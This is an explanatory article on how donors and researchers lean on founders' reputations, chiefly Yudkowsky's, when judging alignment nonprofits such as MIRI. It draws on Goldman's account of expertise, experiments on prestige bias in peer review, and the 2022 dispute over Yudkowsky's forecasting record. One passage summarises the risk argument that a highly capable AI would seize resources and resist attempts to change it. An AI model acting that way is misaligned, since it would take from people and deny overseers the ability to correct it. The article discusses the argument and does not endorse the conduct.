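# Deference to founders and prominent thinkers in judging alignment organizations

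## What are alignment organizations, and why do judgements of them lean on founders?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that are good for people, and to keep doing so once they are more capable than their builders. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the problem into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to state beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes that early versions will contain. Alignment research nonprofits are charities that pay people to work on questions like these. Some study the mathematics of reasoning, others run experiments on existing models, and many also write essays and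 host workshops. These nonprofits have little to sell, so they depend on donors and recruits who think the work is worth supporting.

The largest funder in this history is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014, working most closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A funder of that size can have staff read papers, interview researchers and pay outside reviewers. Small donors can't, but their money still matters. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, against a goal of $6 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The institute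 then received $10 million from Moskovitz, more than five times what the small donors gave.

Job applicants also judge these groups, arguably with more at stake, since they commit years of work. Other researchers judge them when deciding whether to build on the groups' papers.

### MIRI, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first goal, by MIRI's own account, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to see aligning such a system with human values as a separate problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to it. The institute took its present name in January 2013. Singularity University had just acquired its annual conference, and the institute had agreed to change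 its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It also handed its work on teaching rationality to a separate group and kept what MIRI (2013) called "a singular focus on research".

That research became known as agent foundations, a theoretical agenda on how to describe an ideal reasoning and deciding agent mathematically. The part called highly reliable agent design (HRAD) seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. One HRAD problem, for example, concerns prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealized learner that watches a stream of bits and predicts the next one, favouring simple explanations. This learner sits outside the world it predicts, whereas a real machine is part of its world. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define the prediction problem for a learner in that position, including which worlds it should treat as possible, given that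 it has to exist in them, and how its guesses should be scored.

MIRI has since moved away from this work. Its leaders wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. abramdemski (2024), a researcher who lost his job in the change, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the agent foundations team.

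Yudkowsky was well known before the agenda existed, and his reputation extends beyond his work at the institute. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the alignment debate has taken place, grew out of those posts. He is best known for arguing, roughly, that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system far more intelligent than people would tend to acquire resources that people use, and to resist attempts to change it, unless someone had designed it not to. Early versions of the argument usually included a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, leaving no time to correct errors.

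Others worried about dangerous AI before Yudkowsky did, but Open Philanthropy found that MIRI was writing about alignment publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid the subject much attention. The best-known book making the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularizing the concern, even though it argues that people trusted Yudkowsky's forecasts too much.

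### Why the research is hard to assess

Work on agent foundations began before the systems it was meant to make safe existed, so nobody could test the theory on them. Soares and Fallenstein thought such systems might be ten years away or a hundred.

They answered with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution as a search through a tree of possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but the idea became the basic tool of computer chess. MIRI hoped to find ideas of that kind for intelligence in general. That hope is reasonable, but such work is hard to evaluate because a sound conceptual advance and a dead end can look much the same until somebody builds something with one of them.

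Academic fields offer limited help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, observe that HRAD touches philosophy, mathematics and computer science, but that none of these disciplines has embraced it or fully evaluated it. In decision theory, for example, academic philosophers mostly compare two established theories of rational choice, the causal and the evidential, while HRAD researchers work almost entirely on a newer one, functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out themselves. A professor of decision theory could check the reasoning and still have no view on whether the work makes AI safer.

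Even supporters disagree about how it would. Rice and Manheim collect four arguments for HRAD:

- The work sheds some light on topics relevant to safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do.
- People are confused about what an agent is, and they have no hope of aligning advanced systems until they are less so.
- A precise theory would let people design a safe agent from the ground up.
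- A precise theory would let people predict the behaviour of any agent, including one built by methods nobody understands.

The last two arguments differ in how many systems a theory must cover. Designing a safe agent requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how at least one system will act. The prediction argument requires this for every system. A theorem about idealized reasoners might count as a decent success on the modest argument and as next to nothing on the most ambitious one, so a reviewer has to decide which claim to assess before judging the work. Supporters have sometimes used several of these arguments at once, or left it unclear which they meant.

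Qualified reviewers are also scarce. When Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016, it concluded that relatively few people clearly had the right background to assess the work, and for one paper it found only one external reviewer. People who know the subject well often chose it because they already found the argument for AI risk convincing. Emrik, a commenter on an essay about deference, thought this kind of selection probably affects experts on existential risk generally.

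Some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. If a group claims that a technique changes how an existing model behaves, others can try the technique. Theory aimed at future machines, which is what MIRI worked on, is the hardest to judge. Readers who can't tell whether a result matters can easily rely on the author's name instead. Judging the same work more favourably because its author is well known is called prestige bias.

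### What people defer about

Deference means moving one's belief or decision toward another person's because that person holds it, beyond what their stated arguments would justify. A reader who checks an argument, finds it good and changes her mind has not deferred, but if she moves further than the argument warrants because of who made it, the extra movement is deference. Deference also differs from averaging everybody's opinions, since a person can pick one thinker and ignore the crowd, as Issa Rice points out in *Epistemic deference*. A thinker's deference weight is the share of influence that a person gives them over her beliefs or resources.

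Most deference is ordinary, like asking someone who knows a town where to get coffee, the example Cotton-Barratt starts from in *Deferring* (2022). He distinguishes this kind, which rests on the other person knowing better, from deference to authority, as when an employee follows the boss's plan because the team needs one. At a founder-led institute, the same person may be both the boss and the presumed expert. Cotton-Barratt warns that employees in this position can slide into believing things they had only agreed to act on.

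His advice on when to defer is hard to apply here. He recommends deferring on important questions where a person's own views would get only weak feedback, and early on in a field that has agreed measures of progress. He deliberately leaves out fields without such measures, and says he is more confused about those. Theoretical alignment research has weak feedback and no agreed measure of progress, so a newcomer has good reason to defer to someone but little basis for choosing whom.

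A person's inside view is what she believes from her own models and arguments, before adjusting for the disagreement of others. Her all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, for reasoning from the details of a case instead of from the record of similar cases.) *Independent impressions* gives a personal example in a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its author finds it plausible that a permanent dystopia is more likely than human extinction, but notices that few people who have studied the question agree, and so makes career decisions on the adjusted view. The author still reports the unadjusted view, because otherwise a community can end up more certain and more uniform than its evidence justifies.

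That worry arises from deference cascades, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Suppose an applicant trusts an institute because a funder supports it, the funder relied on a well-known researcher, and the researcher relied on the founder's word. The applicant sees three endorsements, but all three rest on the founder's judgement. If the founder later changes his mind, the applicant may not hear about it for a while. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck (2020) suggests keeping a map of the steps in an argument that one is taking on faith, which is a partial remedy.

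Trust in a founder covers at least three separate things: his estimate of the risk, his judgment about which research is worth doing, and his organization's claim to money and staff.

The natural evidence for judging a risk estimate is a track record, meaning past predictions, decisions and results used as a sign of future reliability. Even a good record may be limited evidence. Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, at first dismissed a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would take over the work of software engineers, but now leaves his own coding to AI. In a Washington Post story relayed by Reporter.gr's *How realistic are the predictions of humanity's extinction within 10 years?* (2026, in Greek), he credited AI safety advocates with remarkable foresight about the technology, but added that being right about recent trends does not mean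 that more speculative predictions will come true.

Research taste is a sense of which problems and ideas deserve attention, and someone can have it and still be badly calibrated about probabilities. This distinction came up in the 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's record, when a critic of Garfinkel's post argued that deference is mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight.

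The claim that an organization deserves money and staff needs yet another kind of evidence, about what the organization produces, how well its managers run it, and what other groups would do with the same resources. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* bluntly asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over the alternatives.

Trusting a founder's estimate of AI risk does little to show which alignment organization to fund. Imagine a donor in 2020 who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, reads Yudkowsky, and moves to 50 percent largely because she trusts him. If she values each group by the share of the danger it removes, every group is now worth ten times as much to her, but their ranking is the same. To prefer MIRI, she also needs beliefs about whether its theorems reduce the danger. Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism might supply some of them, since unusual approaches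 look better if the ordinary ones are going to fail. But by MIRI's own account, its leaders came to doubt in 2020 that its existing research directions would succeed in time, and began to look for others. If the donor had funded more of the same research because she trusted their view of the danger, she would have been funding a program that its own leaders were coming to doubt.

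## When is a founder's reputation evidence about an organization's research?

Donors who can't assess an organization's theorems still have to decide whether to fund more of that work. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied the general form of this problem, which is how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust without first becoming an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right.

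Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have: the experts' own arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A donor judging an alignment group can use all five, though some help much more than others.

### What a donor can check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which a novice can check, and esoteric ones, which she can't. Yudkowsky made much of his case for worrying about AI in ordinary prose, and a patient reader can follow it. The claim that a certain theorem about idealized reasoners will make a future machine safer is esoteric for nearly everybody.

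A donor can still learn something by watching a dispute. Goldman thinks that if one side answers every objection and the other does not, a novice may take this as an inconclusive sign that the first side has greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. For the same reason, if a group's founder is a gifted essayist who wins most of his public arguments about the danger of AI, this tells a donor little about the group's mathematics.

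Credentials work when established authorities certify newcomers, so they are of limited use for agent foundations, which no academic discipline has adopted. A donor may treat a large funder's grant as a substitute credential, but she needs to know whether the funder's staff examined the research or supported the group for some other reason.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A founder who has spent decades on an agenda has an obvious interest in its success, while rival researchers competing for the same donors have an interest in its failure. A bias that a whole field shares, such as an existing belief in AI risk, is harder to notice.

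Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice who can't judge an expert's new claims may still be able to judge old ones, he argues, because a claim that only experts can assess now can become one that anyone can check later. Few people could work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there can look up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy.

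Forecasts about AI can be checked in this way. Claims about aligning future systems can't be checked in time to help the donor, but she can look at nearer-term results, such as whether the group solved the problems it set itself and whether other researchers used the solutions.

A donor who uses a founder's record to judge research also needs that record to be in research. The 2022 dispute was partly about a different question, how much extra trust a pioneer's later forecasts deserve.

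### A worked example

Suppose a donor gives a research agenda a 10 percent chance of being valuable, which is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the agenda is valuable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agenda is worthless. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The founder is well known, and she judges that a reputation like his is three times as likely to accompany a valuable agenda as a worthless one. Her odds therefore rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Then outside reviewers report unfavourably. She thinks reviewers like these would report unfavourably on a valuable agenda only a quarter as often as on a worthless one, so her odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8 percent. If she has no other evidence, she should keep that estimate. It is still higher than it would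 have been without the founder's reputation, when the same review would have left her below 3 percent.

Two mistakes could raise her estimate of the agenda again. She might treat the admiration of three people she respects as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, which would multiply her odds by eight and take her to 40 percent. But if all three admire the agenda because of the founder's reputation, she has counted that reputation four times. Or she might decide that the reviewers were unqualified and ignore them, which would leave her at 25 percent.

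| What the donor takes into account | Odds | Chance that the agenda is valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1:9 | 10% |
| Reputation | 1:3 | 25% |
| Reputation and review | 1:12 | 8% |
| Reputation, review and three "independent" admirers | 2:3 | 40% |
| Reputation, with the review dismissed | 1:3 | 25% |
| Reputation and the admirers, with the review dismissed | 8:3 | 73% |

These mistakes, double counting and discounting bad news, are the two ways reputation can keep research from being judged by its results. Either mistake hides most of the review's effect, and a donor who makes both ends up far more confident than she was before anyone examined the work.

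Using the reputation once is reasonable. How much it should count depends on how the founder earned it. If he is known mainly for persuasive essays on why the problem matters, the donor might use a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, which would raise her estimate only from 10 to 14 percent. A reputation for earlier results of the same kind could justify a ratio above 3.

How much the founder's reputation should count also depends on what other evidence the donor has. A new institute has produced nothing yet, so its founder's past is some of the best evidence available. Ten years later the institute should have results, and a few competent assessments of them can easily outweigh the founder's reputation. In the example, a second independent review as unfavorable as the first would lower the donor's estimate to 2 percent.

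### Agreement that adds nothing

Goldman's discussion of agreement explains why the three admirers might add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

The argument uses the same arithmetic as the donor's example. Suppose X believes a claim, and Y then comes to believe it too. Someone who has already taken X's belief into account should multiply her odds by

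P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. If Y agrees 80 percent of the time in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1, and the odds still don't change. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y had some chance of noticing X's mistakes.

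Y could have such a chance by reaching the belief through separate evidence, or by checking X's reasoning for errors. If a mathematician who disliked MIRI's general outlook checked one of its proofs and found it sound, her agreement would be some evidence, at least about that proof. A reader who loved Yudkowsky's essays and assumed that the mathematics was equally good would give the donor no new evidence about the mathematics.

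Goldman rejects the assumption that experts are independent until there is evidence that they aren't, because people who work on the same subject have very often learned from the same third person, even if they never influenced each other. That seems especially likely in a small field like alignment, where many people read the same few authors first. But Goldman thinks near-unanimity among scientists who regularly criticize one another can still count for a good deal.

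In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how even sensible people can fall into an information cascade, in which each person sets aside her own information and copies those who chose before her. In a simple version, donors decide one after another whether to fund a group that has an even chance of being good. Each has a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time and can see the earlier donors' decisions but not their hints. If her hint and the earlier decisions cancel out, she follows her hint.

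The first donor follows her own hint. If she and the second donor both fund the group, a third donor with an unfavourable hint reasons that there were two favourable hints before hers, and funds it anyway. Everyone after her is in the same position. With these numbers, a bad group ends up with the support of every later donor about 16 percent of the time. A hundred donors who pooled their hints would almost never fund a bad group.

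So 99 earlier grants may give a donor only two hints' worth of information. This makes a cascade fragile if donors understand it, since one published review as informative as the one in the worked example is then enough to make them follow their own hints again. Double counting makes the cascade hard to break, because donors who take the 99 grants for 99 separate judgements will see the review as negligible.

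Unlike donors in the simple model, real alignment donors talk to each other, and some publish their reasons, which should help. The model fits best when a funder announces who received money but says little about why.

### When a donor may set a bad review aside

Ignoring a review means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct if the reviewers would have been equally negative about a valuable agenda. This can happen when reviewers lack the relevant background or assess a more ambitious claim than the group made.

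But doubt about the reviewers is usually partial. Suppose the donor thinks there is an even chance that the reviewers were competent. Competent reviewers would condemn 20 percent of valuable agendas and 80 percent of worthless ones, and incompetent reviewers would condemn 80 percent of both. Overall, a valuable agenda would have a 50 percent chance of being condemned and a worthless one an 80 percent chance, so the bad review lowers her estimate that the agenda is valuable from 25 percent to about 17. She could dismiss the review entirely only if she were sure that the reviewers couldn't tell good work from bad.

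She should also decide whether the reviewers are qualified before she learns what they concluded. Suppose she accepts favourable reviews at full strength but finds a reason to dismiss unfavourable ones. A favourable review would raise her estimate from 25 to 57 percent, and an unfavourable one would leave it at 25. On average, she would end up at 36 percent. Commissioning a review would then be enough to make her more optimistic, which can't be right, because ordering one tells her nothing about the agenda.

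The founder's reputation is a bad reason to dismiss reviewers. A donor who has already allowed for his reputation counts it twice if she reasons that he is brilliant, so the reviewers must have misunderstood him. A better reason would be a specific mistake she can check, such as a step in the argument that the reviewers misread.

### Experiments on famous names

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that says those who have will be given more. Part of the effect could be ordinary inference. According to the summary of Merton's explanation in *Factors affecting time to publication in information science*, judgements of the average quality of eminent scientists' past work serve to validate what they produce next. The donor does much the same with her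 ratio of 3. The credit becomes excessive when a scientist's name changes how people read work they have in front of them.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects peer review. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation couldn't explain a difference in the reviews. A journal editor sent out about 3,300 invitations to review the paper. Each group of reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

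Some of the invitations also named an author. Among people who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review when the invitation named the laureate, compared with 30.7 percent when it named no one. To keep this self-selection out of the main comparison, Huber and colleagues focused on 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had named no one.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
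|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks for novelty and for how well the data supported the conclusions. More experienced reviewers were no less affected. These effects are very large, but they come from one paper and an extreme gap in fame. The reviewers also knew that their reports would be part of a study.

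The result suggests how people can double count reputation without being careless. If an author's name influences a reviewer, the reviewer's verdict already reflects the author's reputation. An editor who then gives the author extra credit for being eminent counts that reputation twice. A donor who reads a favourable report on a famous founder's work can easily do the same.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, found a smaller effect over many more papers at a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two equal groups, one of which could see who the authors were. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including at least three at earlier meetings of the conference.

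Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, after adjusting for the quality scores given by reviewers who could not see names. That would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable review to 62 percent. The multipliers were 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. The estimate for fame is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.05 to 2.5. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, so the two groups may also have differed in why they chose a paper.

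A bias of this size would weaken good reviews without making them worthless. Suppose reviewers who can't see names would favour 80 percent of good papers and 40 percent of weak ones, so good papers are twice as likely to get a favourable review. If a famous name multiplies the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, those figures rise to about 87 and 52 percent, and good papers are only about 1.7 times as likely to get one. An unfavourable review becomes slightly more informative, because the reviewer reached it despite the name, so a donor has if anything more reason to take it seriously when the reviewer knew the paper was by a famous founder.

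Results from other studies are less consistent. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank on 1,498 economics papers, in which hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom institutions. Authors from middle-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) summarizes a more recent comparison of submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making. Early-career applicants scored slightly worse under anonymous review, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple prestige bias. Differences between individual reviewers had by far the largest effect.

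At the computer science conference, the quality scores of two reviewers who couldn't see names had a correlation of only 0.38. A donor should therefore treat a single report as weak evidence, whether it is favourable or unfavourable. Asking more reviewers helps to reduce this noise. Agreement among people who know the author's name is a poor substitute, since they may all be responding to the name. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* reports that reviewers in one study disagreed more when they couldn't see who had written a paper. Hiding names also reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped.

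These results apply only partly to alignment nonprofits. The reviewers in the experiments had a finished paper to read, so the author's name should have given them little extra information. A donor is usually paying for work that doesn't exist yet, so the founder's past is a legitimate part of the decision. The experiments make it plausible that people who read a founder's papers rate them too highly because of the founder's name, but they can't show that donors give founders too much weight overall.

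Fame is also more local in alignment than in economics. Yudkowsky's name might affect a LessWrong reader somewhat as Smith's affected finance researchers, but a mathematics professor may never have heard of him. To that professor, a paper from a small institute outside academia may look more like Inoua's. If so, prestige bias would lead donors from the community to rate the work higher and outside reviewers to rate it lower. This gives a donor a legitimate reason to discount an outside review somewhat, though in the finance experiment the unknown name hurt the paper less than the famous name helped it.

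### What happens to a field after its star dies

A famous researcher could also affect what others choose to work on. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, and the number by other researchers rose by about 9 percent. Within five years the other researchers had made up for the loss. Much of the increase came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. It was greatest among papers that later became highly cited, and the number in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent.

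Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure than that stars had been blocking their rivals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. The increase after a star's death was also about 13 percent where the star had been among the more cited, compared with about 4 percent among the less cited. This supports their explanation, though they caution that such comparisons between kinds of star are correlations. The stars had not necessarily been wrong, since the newcomers mostly added ideas without overturning existing ones.

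They also warn against applying the findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. Agent foundations is much closer to pure mathematics. A biomedical subfield has thousands of trained people in neighboring fields who could move in when a star scientist is gone. A theoretical alignment agenda may have only a handful, some of them employed by the founder's own institute, so the work might stop if the founder left.

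Still, this kind of deterrence would make an agenda harder for a donor to judge, because it would affect which evidence she sees. The researchers best placed to criticize the agenda, or to build a competing one, might work on something else instead. She would then find few serious critics and no close rival, and could easily mistake that for a sign that the work is good.

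## What did the 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's track record establish?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, which he called "Death with Dignity". He thought advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone, so people working on the problem should try to improve the odds a little and count each small improvement as dignity gained. Because of the date, some readers took the post for a joke. It was serious, although Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the title was a bad one. It sounds like giving up, and Yudkowsky was urging people to do whatever would most improve the chance of survival. In June Yudkowsky set out his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.)

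Garfinkel, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote most of his reply after the April post. He thought the post had affected many people without offering significant new arguments, and would have had much less effect coming from anyone else. Bensinger objected that the post followed hundreds of thousands of words, published in late 2021, on why Yudkowsky thinks alignment is hard. Another commenter doubted that many readers had finished those conversations, which were very long and had no summaries. Someone can also read all the arguments and still defer to Yudkowsky about how much weight they deserve, which is hard to detect, even in oneself.

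*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published on 19 June 2022, argued that people estimating AI risk should give Yudkowsky's opinion no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the question at length. Garfinkel's reasons were that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risk was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

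A reader who did want to defer to Yudkowsky would have had trouble finding out what he believed. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Another participant guessed about 95 percent, reasoning that the higher figure assumed Yudkowsky was never too pessimistic. The second figure implies a chance of survival 500 times as high as the first.

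### Nanotechnology and the first plans for AGI

Garfinkel gave six examples, and regarded only the first two as predictions that had clearly failed.

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010", which it did not. He thought deliberate misuse of it was virtually certain and might destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligent AI to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI.

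Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was like criticizing someone's old school essays. He recalled that at a similar stage he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Yudkowsky also disowns his writing from before 2002 or so on his website. Bensinger accepted that the date was overconfident, but pointed out that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been about as wrong. Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky might have meant only that some misuse was certain, which is a much milder claim than certain extinction.

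Garfinkel replied that many teenagers hold silly opinions, but very few conclude on their own that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organization to deal with it. That seems right, and the example is relevant because it resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI. But it is still a single forecast, made more than twenty years ago by someone who had only just become an adult.

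One commenter raised an odder objection, that survival perhaps shouldn't count against the prediction, because nobody would be around to score it if nanotechnology had killed everybody. Another replied with a story about a friend who is 99 percent sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50 percent chance of exploding each minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, it would be strange to keep trusting the friend about bombs. The first commenter more or less conceded. A failed prediction of doom is still evidence about the person who made it, even if nobody could have credited a correct one.

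The second example concerns Yudkowsky's own work. In 2001 he expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute planned a programming language for this, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky then wrote a long paper on the architecture of general intelligence. By 2005 he was telling potential recruits that a successor to the paper's theory might let a project succeed with fewer people, if they were brilliant.

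None of this produced an AGI, and Garfinkel knew of no significant work that built on it, though he admitted that he had not properly read the technical papers. Habryka pointed out that the date was described as "only a guess" in the original text, and thought 2020 was a defensible forecast to make in 2000. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembered thinking that the premise of Flare was ludicrous, but also that the institute had put almost no effort into it. He added that Yudkowsky had favoured a logical approach because it might be made safe, and had never claimed that other approaches couldn't work.

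Bensinger defended Yudkowsky on most points but conceded that it seemed "very dumb" to believe the institute's first, unvetted idea would lead to AGI, though he didn't blame a 21-year-old for trying. Yudkowsky himself later said that the theory in the long paper was no use for building an AI, but he still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

For a donor judging MIRI's research, this example is more informative than the nanotechnology one because it concerns how well Yudkowsky could judge the promise of his own technical ideas. It is limited evidence, because it is old and because MIRI later changed its purpose from building an AGI to working out how to make one safe. Still, the donor should want some evidence that Yudkowsky's judgement of his own ideas had improved, and a reputation for arguing well about risk doesn't provide it.

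### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for a scenario in which a small team finds some deep new insights, works on them in private for a while, and writes a program smart enough to reprogram itself. The program improves quickly and soon outstrips everyone. Hanson expected slower and more widely shared progress that would depend more on computing power and what he called content (roughly, data).

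Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky meant that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded wrong except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested that it would take some years to reach a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, and then more. Garfinkel regards even this moderated version as extreme. That is hard to dispute, since two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred.

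What had Yudkowsky offered in support? Garfinkel found four main arguments in the debate:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look all that complicated beside a computer operating system, judging by the principles that scientists have worked out.
- Humans vastly outperform chimpanzees, apparently because of a small change in architecture.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it still produced the human mind.

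Garfinkel accepts that a short program might be enough for human-level intelligence and, going by the size of the genome, suggests that something like 10 million lines of code could do it. That doesn't mean a small team could find and run the program with few resources, because the code for training a system might be short while the training itself takes an enormous amount of computing power. The other arguments have the same problem, since evolution is also a simple procedure that ran for a very long time.

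The replies showed how hard it is to judge whether Yudkowsky or Hanson had predicted better. Habryka thought Yudkowsky had been approximately right, and cited Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano replied that he had meant Hanson's predictions about when AI would arrive, and Habryka amended his comment. Christiano thought the world looked more like Hanson's picture of gradual progress spread across many groups, and he mostly agreed with Garfinkel.

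Branwen argued the opposite. He observed that modern AI consists of very simple general architectures, which fit in a few dozen lines of code and have taken over one specialist field after another. Hanson had expected many separate tools, each made by experts for its own problem. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had put too much weight on separate modules and had praised Cyc, a long-running project to hand-code common sense that now looks like a dead end.

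Bensinger's verdict may be the most useful, because he broke the question up and conceded part of it. He thought Yudkowsky had overrated the chance of a clean, understandable route to AGI and underrated the chance of a messy, brute-force one. He thought this had led Yudkowsky to underestimate how much computing power AGI would need and to overestimate the importance of programs that rewrite themselves. Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky should lose credit, compared with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for failing to foresee the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data). But Bensinger denied that Hanson had won, and still expected a large, sharp jump in capabilities.

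### Arguments that can't be scored like forecasts

Garfinkel's fourth example is that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time couldn't support that estimate, because they depended on a fast takeoff that nobody had properly established. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, discusses an intelligence explosion at length before it turns to an AI's possible goals.

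Habryka disagreed. He thought the arguments were tight enough and depended little on whether AI took a week or four years to go far beyond human ability. He also put the chance of doom above 50 percent, so he thought Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident. When Garfinkel cited passages that rely on a fast takeoff, Habryka accepted that a takeoff lasting somewhere between one week and ten years was a core premise.

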